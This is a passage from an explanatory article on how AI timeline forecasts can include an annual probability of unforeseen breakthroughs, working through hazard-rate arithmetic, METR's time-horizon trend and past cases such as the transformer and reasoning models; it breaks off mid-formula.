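# Annual probabilities of unforeseen breakthroughs in AI timeline forecasts

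## Why some timeline forecasts include a chance of breakthrough

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. Some forecasters ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can do, while others ask about a narrower milestone such as the full automation of programming. Most give a probability distribution instead of a single date, for example a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. The median is the year by which the probability reaches 50%.

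Forecasters can arrive at such a distribution in several ways. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes one in which the forecaster considers how AI works internally, guesses which developments matter most and builds the distribution from those guesses. Another is to extend a measured trend in AI capability. Below, a *trend forecast* means the part of a timeline forecast that extends past progress, with no separate allowance for breakthroughs. A *breakthrough* is a new method that lifts AI capability well above the existing trend, though forecasters set different thresholds.

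Some forecasters add the chance of a breakthrough as an *annual rate*, the probability that it happens in a given year if it has not happened already. Statisticians call this a hazard rate.

### What the trend covers

The trend that forecasters most often extend in the work discussed here comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks that took them anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They then ran AI models from the years 2019 to 2025 on the same 170 tasks, about eight times each. For every model they fitted a curve on which the chance of success falls as the task gets longer:

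p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so the model succeeds half the time when t equals h. This task length h, measured in skilled-human time, is the model's 50% *time horizon*. The same method gives an 80% horizon, which was four to six times shorter.

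The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for its o3, released in April 2025. On a logarithmic scale, the models in between lie close to a straight line, with the horizon doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240).

One month of work is about 167 hours, some 91 times o3's horizon, so reaching it takes six and a half doublings. If the horizon keeps doubling every 207 days, that would take 3.7 years, until the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues get a somewhat later central date, the middle of 2029, because the fitted line runs below o3. Their 80% interval is about two years wide.

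That interval is narrow because it reflects only the limited number of tasks and models, the variation between runs and a few choices of method. It leaves out future changes in the trend and the possibility that real work differs from the test tasks, and the paper attributes most of its authors' uncertainty to these two things. An appendix lists factors that could change the trend. Training models to act as agents and automating AI research would probably steepen it, while limits on computing power could flatten it. The measure would stop being useful for AGI, since a system that can do tasks of any length has an infinite horizon. The appendix does not list a new *paradigm*, meaning a family of methods that share a basic design, as today's large language models (LLMs) share the transformer, a neural-network design from 2017.

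How much such an omission matters depends on whether a new method would raise the trend line once or make it steeper. Kwa and colleagues give an example starting from o1, an earlier OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes, and a doubling time of 218 days. On those figures, models would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the starting horizon delays that date by only 0.6 years, whereas doubling the doubling time delays it by another 4.8. Similarly, a method that immediately doubled every model's horizon would bring the date forward by about seven months, while one that doubled the pace of growth would bring it forward by about 2.4 years.

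Forecasters who build on METR's trend allow for surprises, but often in only one direction. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) presents two models of when AI will match and outpace the best programmers at a leading AI company. The second model adds up the months needed to close each gap between good benchmark results and that milestone. The last item covers unknown unknowns, for which Lifland's median is 5.5 months and Jurkovic's is 3. This item can only push the date later. The list has no matching item for an unknown method that would bring the date forward, although the models do let growth accelerate for other reasons.

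### Two stated rates: 8% and 0.3% a year

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said forecasters should have some credence on "new breakthroughs e.g. neuralese, online learning, whatever" and suggested "Maybe like 8%/yr?" He meant a breakthrough that would bring superhuman coders "within a year or two", once engineers had scaled it up and adjusted it. Another commenter quoted these remarks in an online discussion of whether METR's trend would keep accelerating.

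A *superhuman coder* is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Under Lifland and Jurkovic's full definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has human research engineers, and each copy would on average finish the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The system does not have to be able to choose which experiments to run.

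Kokotajlo's 8% is the annual chance of discovering the breakthrough. Superhuman coders would follow a year or two later, and only after engineers had scaled the method up. The 8% also doesn't cover every way superhuman coders could arrive in a given year, because the trend might produce them without a breakthrough. The figure reads like a rough personal guess, since he phrased it tentatively ("maybe like", with a question mark) and showed no calculation.

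Epoch AI, explaining a method by the researcher Tom Davidson, reports a central estimate of 8% for the total probability of AGI by 2036, given that nobody has built it yet. Kokotajlo's 8% is a yearly rate, so a reader who mistook one for the other would be wrong by a large factor.

Another commenter put the chance "much closer to 0.3% a year from 2025-2027", about one twenty-seventh of Kokotajlo's figure, arguing that the necessary changes to a model's architecture take time. This commenter was writing about neuralese, online or continual learning, and forms of long-term memory that go beyond a longer context window (the stretch of text a model can take in at once). The estimate implies little about the 2030s, and the same commenter expected breakthroughs and cheaper computing to bring advanced AI before the second half of the century.

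The gap between the two numbers may overstate the disagreement. Kokotajlo described a discovery that can take up to two years to produce results. The other commenter doubted that researchers would get such methods to *work* very soon, and did not set a threshold as specific as superhuman coders. Someone could think researchers have a fair chance of finding the right idea in 2027 but almost no chance of getting it into a frontier model that year.

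### The named candidates

Three kinds of method come up repeatedly in these discussions.

Current reasoning models write out their intermediate steps in words and read them back. With *latent reasoning*, which Kokotajlo calls neuralese, a model would instead pass internal vectors (long lists of numbers) from step to step, and these can carry more information than a written word.

*Continual learning* is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without full retraining. In *online learning*, a form of continual learning, the system updates its weights (the numbers set during training) as new data arrive.

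*Diffusion language models* produce text by refining many tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel over several passes, while a standard model generates one token after another. The commenter who quoted Kokotajlo, not Kokotajlo himself, named them and pointed out that Google had already previewed one, Gemini Diffusion.

The candidates that have names, including one with a working preview, are partly foreseen, since researchers can read about them and companies can fund them. But they cannot foresee which candidate will work at the scale of a frontier model, or in what year. The breakthrough could also be something nobody has named, a possibility covered by the "whatever" at the end of Kokotajlo's list. His 8% is a rate for all these possibilities together. It cannot be divided among the candidates without further assumptions, and the failure of any one of them would lower it only somewhat.

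### Shortcut or missing piece

Forecasters bring breakthroughs into a timeline for two different reasons, and these pull the date in opposite directions.

Some forecasters expect the current trend to lead to advanced AI eventually, but include a chance of breakthrough because a new method might get there sooner. This matters most for the earliest dates in a forecast. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expected METR's horizon to double about every 170 days. At that pace, models would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in 2029. He expected the full automation of research engineering to take around two more years, and the automation of all AI research and development perhaps three to eighteen months after that, which puts the end of the process between late 2031 and early 2033. Any probability assigned to 2027 therefore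 has to come from something other than the trend, and Greenblatt concluded that most timelines with full automation before 2028 now involved "some reasonably large trend-breaking breakthrough". On this view, the annual probability of a breakthrough largely determines how likely the earliest dates are, even if it hardly changes the median.

However, the probability of early arrival can rise without any new paradigm. In August 2025, Greenblatt put the probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at about 15%. He raised this to a bit below 30% in a later Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He also reported much faster progress in some areas and now expected far better results on large software tasks whose output is easy to check. The increase in his forecast, based on what existing methods can do, is as large as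 the entire probability many people assign to breakthroughs.

Other forecasters think AGI requires a breakthrough. In a June 2025 discussion of continual learning, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) argued that it is hard to get ordinary humanlike labour out of LLMs, and that companies' slowness to adopt them does not explain the difficulty. If that is right and scaling does not solve the problem, the current trend will not lead to AGI, and the arrival date depends on when someone finds the missing method. A low annual rate of breakthroughs then implies a late forecast, whereas a forecaster who sees breakthroughs only as shortcuts would keep the trend forecast.

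Kokotajlo leans towards the first view without ruling out the second. In his contribution to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (30 December 2025), he called most talk of the paradigm's limits unimpressive, but thought continual learning and data efficiency (how much a system learns from a given amount of data) were plausible limits. He also doubted that AI needs to overcome either one to speed up AI research dramatically. On METR's trend, he left open whether to model new paradigms "as a % chance per year of changing the slope", so the approach behind that summer's 8% figure was not yet settled.

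In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander makes a case for adding no allowance for breakthroughs. He argues that new paradigms have in the past allowed scaling to continue once an older approach stopped turning extra computing power into better results. In his view, companies have little reason to gamble on an untested design while the current one still improves. When it stalls, they will try existing proposals, and progress will resume from the same place at about the same rate. His landmarks include the chatbot training methods of 2022 and the step-by-step reasoning of 2024. Both fall within the years to which METR fitted its line, so the 207-day doubling time already reflects some past breakthroughs, and a forecaster who adds an allowance for more of the same counts them twice.

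The record since 2024 supports this only in part. Redwood Research gives doubling times of roughly 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, so growth did speed up, by about 50%, around the time reasoning models appeared. Greenblatt thought the data were also consistent with a single jump when o3 was released, and Kokotajlo expected growth to fall back towards its older pace once companies could no longer scale up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) so quickly.

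Kokotajlo's breakthrough would have to do more than keep the existing trend going. In early 2025 the 80% time horizon was 15 minutes. Jurkovic's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs was a month and a half of work, about 250 hours, and Lifland's was ten years. Even the lower estimate is ten doublings above 15 minutes. To grow that much in two years, the horizon would have had to double every 73 days, nearly three times the long-run pace. A method that only keeps the old trend going belongs in the trend forecast, so an annual rate of breakthroughs added to that forecast should count only discoveries large enough to raise progress well above the trend.

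## What a probability per year implies

A chance of 8% a year implies about a 34% chance over five years, not 40%, because each year's 8% applies only if no breakthrough happened in the years before. Adding the yearly chances together ignores this and would give a total above 100% by the thirteenth year.

It is easier to work with the chance that nothing happens. Let p be the probability of a breakthrough in a given year. One year passes without a breakthrough with probability 1 − p. If p stays the same, n years in a row do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of a breakthrough within n years is what remains:

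P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance of a breakthrough is 8% a year, the chance of none in five years is 0.92^5, or 66%, so the chance of at least one is 34%. The median wait in the table is the time by which the chance of a breakthrough having happened reaches 50%.

| Annual probability | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 231 years |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 69 years |
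| 3% | 14.1% | 26.3% | 23 years |
| 8% | 34.1% | 56.6% | 8.3 years |
| 15% | 55.6% | 80.3% | 4.3 years |

Adding annual probabilities is accurate enough when they are small. Five years at 0.3% come to about 1.5% whether the rates are added or compounded. At 15% a year, adding gives 75% over five years instead of the correct 56%. The 0.3% estimate covered only 2025 to 2027, and over those three years it implies a probability of 0.9%, compared with 22% at Kokotajlo's rate.

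Flood forecasting uses the same arithmetic. The US Geological Survey (USGS), in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, explains that a "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year. A house exposed to such a flood has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. People misread the name as meaning that these floods come at regular intervals. In 98 years of records for the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between "10-year floods" ranged from 4 to 28 years. The USGS now encourages people to state the annual probability instead, because the name causes this confusion.

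By the same naming convention, Kokotajlo's breakthrough would be a "12.5-year" event. That average wait is longer than the median of 8.3 years because a few very long waits raise the average. Even if 8% were exactly right, there would be a 19% chance of twenty years without a breakthrough.

### The continuous rate

A breakthrough can come at any time of year, so statisticians often replace the yearly probability with a continuous rate. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, sets out the standard definitions. The survival function S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. The hazard function λ(t) is the probability density of the event at time t, divided by S(t), so it measures how likely the event is at that moment if it has not happened before. When the hazard is a constant r, survival falls exponentially:

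S(t) = e^(−rt)

Setting t to one year gives the link between the rate and the yearly probability:

p = 1 − e^(−r), and therefore r = −ln(1 − p)

An annual probability of 8% corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.083 a year, and 0.3% to 0.003, so the two numbers are nearly equal at these levels. The gap widens at higher values, and a continuous rate of 1 a year means a 63% chance within the year. The rate can also exceed 1, unlike a probability. The continuous rate can also be used to calculate the chance over part of a year. For example, an annual probability of 8% implies a 4.1% chance within six months.

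Statisticians call a constant rate memoryless because the expected remaining wait does not depend on how long one has already waited. Someone who adopted a constant 8% in mid-2025 would have put the median date for the discovery in late 2033. If the discovery had not happened by mid-2030, the same rate would put the median in late 2038. The median date keeps getting later for as long as the forecaster keeps the rate and no discovery happens. Whether the forecaster should keep the rate depends on how sure they were of it to begin with.

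### The delay between discovery and effect

Superhuman coders would follow Kokotajlo's breakthrough only after a year or two. If the delay is d years, a discovery has an effect within n years only if it comes in the first n − d of them. For any n longer than the delay, the chance is

B(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^(n − d)

If a discovery takes two years to have an effect, only discoveries in the first three years count towards a five-year forecast. At 8% a year, this lowers the chance from 34% to 22%, while a one-year delay lowers it to 28%. Real delays vary, but a fixed delay is enough to show that short forecasts are affected most, proportionally. A two-year delay lowers the chance from 57% to 49% over ten years and from 22% to 8% over three years. Within two years, the chance is zero.

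This calculation assumes that nobody has made the discovery yet, which a forecaster may not know. A method that already exists as a preview, as Gemini Diffusion did in 2025, could turn out to be the breakthrough. Suppose the rate was also 8% a year during the past two years, and there is no way to tell whether a discovery from that time will work at scale. Discoveries from five different years could then take effect within the next five years, and the chance goes back up to 34%. The delay lowers a forecast only to the extent that the forecaster can rule out that the discovery has already happened.

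### Adding the rate to a trend forecast

Suppose a trend forecast gives probability T that superhuman coders arrive within n years, and B is the probability that a breakthrough brings them within the same period. If the two are independent, the chance that neither happens is (1 − T)(1 − B), so the combined forecast is

P = 1 − (1 − T)(1 − B)

An illustrative trend forecast might give a 40% chance of superhuman coders within five years. With an 8% chance of a breakthrough each year and a two-year delay before it takes effect, the probability B that a breakthrough brings superhuman coders within the five years is 22%. The combined probability is 1 − 0.60 × 0.78, or about 53%. At 0.3% a year, B is only 0.9% and the combined probability is about 40.5%. The 8% rate adds 13 percentage points rather than 22 because the trend would have brought superhuman coders in time anyway in 40% of the cases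 where a breakthrough would have done so.

An allowance for breakthroughs therefore matters most where the trend forecast is low. The same 8% rate and two-year delay would raise a five-year trend forecast from 5% to 26%, with breakthroughs accounting for about four fifths of the total. They would raise a trend forecast of 80% to only 84%.

The allowance moves the median more when the median is further away. If the trend forecast reaches 50% after four years, the allowance raises the chance by that date to 58%, and the median moves only a little. If the trend forecast takes ten years to reach 50%, the allowance raises the chance by then to 74%. For someone with long timelines, accepting 8% a year therefore changes more than the early years of the forecast.

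Independence may fail in either direction. More computing power and more researchers could speed up both the trend and the search for new methods. Breakthroughs would then tend to come in the cases where the trend was fast anyway, and would add less than 13 points. They would add more if, as Scott Alexander thinks, companies turn to untested designs mainly when the current one stalls, since breakthroughs would then be concentrated in the cases where the trend alone is late. With T at 40% and B at 22%, the combined probability is 40% if breakthroughs happen only where the trend would have been enough, and 62% if the two never coincide. At 0.3% a year the range is 40% to 41%, so independence hardly matters at that rate.

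The formula also requires a trend forecast that excludes breakthroughs, but a forecast based on METR's line may already include some. Suppose the 40% already includes breakthroughs at 3% a year, with the same two-year delay. Without them, the trend forecast would be 34%, and applying the full 8% a year to that would give 49%. A forecaster who applied the 8% to the original 40% would get 53%, about four points too high.

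Trend forecasts are conditional too. Lifland and Jurkovic assume no large catastrophe, no government or self-imposed slowdown and no major supply chain disruption when they forecast when superhuman coders will arrive. A breakthrough rate added to their forecast has to rest on the same assumptions, and so does the total. If a forecaster saw a 10% chance of an event that would rule out superhuman coders for the whole five years, the 53% would fall to 48%.

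### Several candidates or several necessary steps

Kokotajlo's 8% covers a list of possible methods, any one of which might be enough. Suppose, for example, that latent reasoning, continual learning, diffusion language models and "something nobody has named" each have an independent 2% chance a year of producing the breakthrough. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.98^4, or 7.8%, slightly less than the 8% sum of the yearly probabilities. The corresponding continuous rates add up exactly.

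If researchers then showed that one of the four could not work, the total would fall to 5.9%, provided the others were unaffected. They might be affected, because the people and computing power behind the failed method would move to the remaining three. The methods could also share an obstacle, in which case the failure of one would make the others less likely to work. Medical statisticians face the same problem with competing causes of death. *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions* warns that in many situations it is unreasonable to assume that such causes are independent. If they are not, the observed rate for one cause does not show how many people would die of it if the others were eliminated.

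The arithmetic changes completely if one method is not enough. Superhuman coders might need both continual learning and better data efficiency, for instance. Researchers could look for both at once, or they might be unable to start on the second until the first works. In that last case, the chance of having both within n years is

1 − e^(−rn) · (1 + rn)

where the part subtracted from 1 is the chance of no discovery plus the chance of exactly one. The table compares the possibilities, leaving out any delay between discovery and effect.

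| What superhuman coders require | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two methods, at 8% a year each | 56.6% | 81.1% |
| One particular method, at 8% a year | 34.1% | 56.6% |
| Both methods, with parallel searches | 11.6% | 32.0% |
| Both methods, one after the other | 6.6% | 20.3% |

If the methods must be discovered one after another, the five-year chance falls from 34% to about 7%, and the median wait grows from 8 years to 20. With a two-year delay after the second discovery, breakthroughs would raise the illustrative 40% trend forecast to just under 42%.

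The yearly chance is also no longer constant. It is only about 0.3% in the first year, because both discoveries would have to happen within twelve months. It then rises slowly towards 8% as it becomes more likely that the first discovery has already been made. Two forecasters could agree that researchers have an 8% chance of making a discovery of this kind each year, but give probabilities of AI in the coming year that differ by a factor of more than twenty, because one thinks AI needs one such discovery and the other thinks it needs two.

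In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) studied both kinds of requirement for AGI. His sequential model allows at most one completed step per trial. With one-year trials, that rule would lower the 6.6% in the table to 5.4%, because it excludes two discoveries in the same year. In his models, too, the yearly chance of success starts very low and rises, but it later declines because he treats the difficulty of each step as uncertain.

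Yet extra steps hardly changed Davidson's forecast. In one version, the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4.2% with a single requirement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. He had adjusted the models to give the same chance of success over the first hundred years of AI research, so adding requirements moved probability from the early decades to later ones. He also assumed only that at least one requirement was still unmet in 2020, so just one might have remained. The large drop in the table comes from assuming that both discoveries are still missing. A forecaster who thinks AI needs two breakthroughs therefore has to judge whether researchers have already made one of them.

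### When the forecaster is unsure of the rate

So far p has been a known number, but in practice a forecaster is unsure of it. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) distinguishes the underlying chance of success in each year, which may be constant, from the forecaster's own probability of success next year, which is an average over the possible values of that chance. The average changes as evidence comes in, even if the underlying chance stays the same.

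Take a forecaster who gives equal weight to 8% and 0.3%. Their probability for the first year is the average, 4.15%. An empty year is slightly more likely if the true rate is 0.3% (99.7%) than if it is 8% (92%), so each one shifts some weight towards the lower rate. After n empty years the weight on 8% is

w = 0.92^n / (0.92^n + 0.997^n)

and the probability for the next year is 8% × w + 0.3% × (1 − w).

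| Empty years so far | Weight on 8% | Probability for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 40% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 31% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 17% | 1.6% |

*Computing Individual Risks Based on Family History in Genetic Disease* uses the same weighted average for people who may or may not carry a disease gene. The longer a person stays healthy, the less likely they are to be a carrier, so their estimated risk falls even though nothing in their body has changed. Ord makes the same point about a radioactive substance with an unknown half-life. Its decay rate is constant, but an observer who sees no decay gradually comes to expect it to last longer.

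Ignoring this effect makes a forecast too early. A constant rate of 4.15% would give a 35% chance of a breakthrough within ten years and a median wait of 16 years. The mixture gives a 30% chance within ten years (the average of 57% and 3%) and a median wait of about 30 years, because half of the forecaster's belief is in a rate so low that it contributes almost nothing for decades. The result has long been familiar outside AI forecasting. Sozou (1998) used it in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* to explain why people discount near-term rewards more steeply than distant ones.

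How far the probability eventually falls depends on the lowest rate the forecaster considers possible. In the two-rate example, it levels off at 0.3%. Ord finds that if every continuous rate between zero and some maximum is equally likely at the start, the forecaster's rate after a long wait of t years is close to 1/t, whatever the maximum was. With a maximum equivalent to 8% a year, the yearly probability would start at 4.1% and fall to 3.5% after ten years without a breakthrough and 1.9% after fifty. This is a form of Lindy's law, which says that something that has lasted a given time has an even chance of lasting as long again. The pattern eventually disappears if the forecaster is certain that the rate is above some positive minimum.

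The speed of the decline depends on how firmly the forecaster held the original estimate. Davidson's framework represents this firmness with a number of "virtual successes", where a higher number means a firmer estimate. Epoch AI gives the example of a forecaster who starts at 1 in 100 and then sees a hundred failed trials. With one virtual success the estimate falls to 1 in 200, but with ten it falls only to 1 in 110. The same formula would lower Kokotajlo's 8% to 4.4% after ten years without a breakthrough if he started with one virtual success, and to 7.4% if he started with ten.

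A few years without a breakthrough are weak evidence. Three such years, the length of the period from 2025 to 2027, would lower a forecaster's weight on an annual probability of 8% from 50% to 44% if the alternative were 0.3%. When the competing rates are smaller still, even decades without success may shift the weights only modestly. Davidson gave equal initial weights to two versions of his model, one starting at 1 in 100 a year and the other at 1 in 1,000. The absence of AGI from 1956 to 2020 moved those weights only to 39% and 61%, respectively. A success is far more informative than a year without one. If a breakthrough came in the first year, the forecaster choosing between 8% and 0.3% would put 96% on the higher rate.

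The delay between a discovery and its visible effects slows learning further. If the delay is two years, ten years without superhuman coders rule out discoveries only in the first eight, and the probability for the next year would be 3.0% instead of 2.7%. The true rate may also change. The USGS warns that the size of a 100-year flood can change as land use and climate alter the river. More researchers and more computing power could raise the rate of AI breakthroughs, so a forecaster who still says 8% after several years without one may be expecting growth in research to offset the evidence from those years.

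## What counts as a breakthrough

A forecaster who counts the years without a breakthrough needs a rule for which event would end the count. A new method passes through at least four events, sometimes years apart:

- Researchers publish the idea.
- Someone shows that it works in a small model.
- A leading developer builds it into one of its main models.
- A model that uses it reaches a stated capability, such as superhuman coding.

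The annual rate of breakthroughs depends on which event counts as one. Researchers publish many ideas that never work, and developers pass over some that do, so working ideas are rarer than published ones, and adopted ideas are rarer still. Someone could expect a promising idea almost every year and still think that ideas leading to superhuman coders come decades apart.

Kokotajlo requires a breakthrough to bring superhuman coders within a year or two, but he doesn't say when that period starts. Suppose researchers publish a method in 2027 and get it to work in a small model in 2028. A leading company adopts it in 2030 and has superhuman coders in 2031. The method counts as a 2030 breakthrough if the period starts at adoption, but it doesn't qualify if the period starts at publication, because it then took four years. Kokotajlo allows time for engineers to scale the method up, which suggests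 that his period starts before adoption, perhaps with the first small demonstration. In that case the method took three years, one more than the limit.

### The transformer

Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a text one word at a time. The transformer, introduced that year, relies on attention, a mechanism that lets a model draw directly on any earlier part of the text. Researchers had already added attention to translation systems in 2014, so it is hard to date the idea precisely.

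A small test could have revealed the transformer's advantage. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters (adjustable weights) and LSTMs of similar size on the same web text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy level of prediction error and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2017 computing budgets gives a factor of about 77. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips, although the researchers had years of published advice on how to tune a transformer.

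OpenAI's GPT-2 used the transformer design in 2019. ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product built on transformers, came out five years after they were invented. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of that delay to scaling up.

The transformer's arrival is hard to see in measures of capability. METR's trend line begins with GPT-2, so it has no pre-transformer period for comparison. In an online debate about continuity in AI, a commenter looked at prediction error over time and saw no jump when transformers appeared. The commenter did see a possible change in slope, but a switch between measures might explain it. Transformers could still have had a large advantage without causing a jump if that advantage grew along with computing budgets.

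### Training from human feedback

In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies OpenAI's InstructGPT, from January 2022, as the earliest model trained this way. OpenAI, a leading developer, demonstrated the method in its own language model, so adoption came almost immediately, and ChatGPT followed the same year.

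The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, InstructGPT scores 104.6, almost the same as the 104.0 of Gopher, a DeepMind model released seven weeks earlier. GPT-3.5, dated March 2022 in the same data, scores 14 points more than InstructGPT, but their uncertainty intervals overlap, and the scores don't isolate the effect of human feedback.

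METR's time horizon allows a longer comparison. It rose from 9 seconds for GPT-3 in May 2020 to 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, doubling every 198 days on average. The long-run doubling time is 207 days, so the introduction of training with human feedback did not visibly raise the horizon above its trend, though it may have helped sustain that trend.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes lists human feedback among the changes that matter but can't really be expressed as efficiency gains. Forecasters who define breakthroughs by commercial effect would probably count it, but those who look for a break in a capability trend would not.

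### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the current reasoning models, in September 2024. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could also reason at length, in February.

The same method would probably have failed a few years earlier. In reinforcement learning, a model that never earns a reward has nothing to learn from. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that the method began to work partly because language models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. A researcher who tried it on a weaker model would have had good reason to give up. An idea that fails a small test may therefore still work later.

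Whether capability jumped in September 2024 depends on the measure. On the ECI, o1-preview scored 135.2, three points above the previous best, and the full o1 reached 142.3 in December. The best score rose by ten points from May to December, a gain that would have taken 14 months at the earlier pace. On METR's measure, o1-preview had a time horizon of 22 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in June. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes in October.

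The evidence for a change in slope is better. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best ECI scores from late 2021 to the end of 2025. Growth rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, a speed-up of 1.85 times (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). The best-fitting date for the change was 8 April 2024, and the whole interval for that date, March 2023 to August 2024, falls before the release of o1-preview. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* describes a similar difficulty, since the faster METR trend began months before that release and several models without built-in reasoning lie on it. The fitting method might explain part of the early timing, because two connected lines can represent a sudden jump only by bending before it.

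Epoch AI's later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump. It compared eight kinds of curve on four measures, checking how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. On three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

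The three measures that sped up lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Developers also began using more computing power for each answer in the same months, so the speed-up may not have come from one discovery. The faster pace has lasted, however. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

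None of these three methods produced superhuman coders within two years. If a breakthrough must produce a clear rise above the earlier trend, reasoning models qualify on most measures, human feedback does not, and it is unclear whether the transformer does. If any method that became standard counts, all three qualify.

### Few large steps or many small ones

If progress consisted only of small, regular improvements, a trend line would capture it and a separate rate for breakthroughs would add little. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether this was true of efficiency gains in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that better algorithms reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

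Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing it needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching from LSTMs to transformers, gives a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9 because the improvements overlapped.

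Most of the missing gain appears only in larger models. In the small experiments, prediction error L fell with computing C along a curve of the form

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

where 1.9 is an error no model can get below. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer with computing budget C, an LSTM therefore needs a budget proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in its budget multiplies that advantage by about 2.4. Extending the curves to the budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360.

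| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes whose benefit does not depend on scale | 2.6× | 12% |

The better balance between model size and training data corrected a mistake. Influential advice from 2020 had led developers to make models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and in 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that the two should grow in equal proportion. Byrnes suggests that the correction took two years because the mistake had little effect on small models and finding it required many expensive training runs.

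Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress is more punctuated than smooth, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. But their totals depend heavily on extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude below the budgets the totals are meant to cover. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, even with the curves held fixed at a point inside the measured range. The two large changes still account for most of the gain in all these versions, so that finding is more secure than the total.

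Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), found a much more gradual pattern. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models using combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, newer text collections produced a 12.0-fold gain over the whole period, or about 51% a year, and newer recipes produced a 3.7-fold gain, or about 24% a year.

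All of their recipes, starting with GPT-2's, already use the transformer, so the study could not have detected a step of that size. It describes the years between such steps, and may miss gains in those years that appear only in large models. The two studies are compatible if progress consists of steady refinement and a few much larger changes.

Other evidence also suggests that improvements vary widely in size. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that AI companies often find improvements equivalent to multiplying their computing power by about 1.2, sometimes by 2 and occasionally by 10. Byrnes doubts that these add up to the several-fold yearly gains Amodei describes. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer, total less than a factor of ten. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites Katja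 Grace's 2013 finding that improvements in older fields, such as chess programs and logic solvers, were mostly incremental and fairly smooth over years.

Large steps are also hard to spot when they are new. A method that scales well may look unremarkable in a small model, or even worse than its rivals. Researchers who date a breakthrough to its first successful small test may therefore recognise the breakthrough only years later, after someone has run a large test.

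### Counting past breakthroughs twice

Since METR's line already reflects some past breakthroughs, an added allowance can count them twice. Splitting the line's slope into two parts shows by how much:

g = g₀ + λ · s

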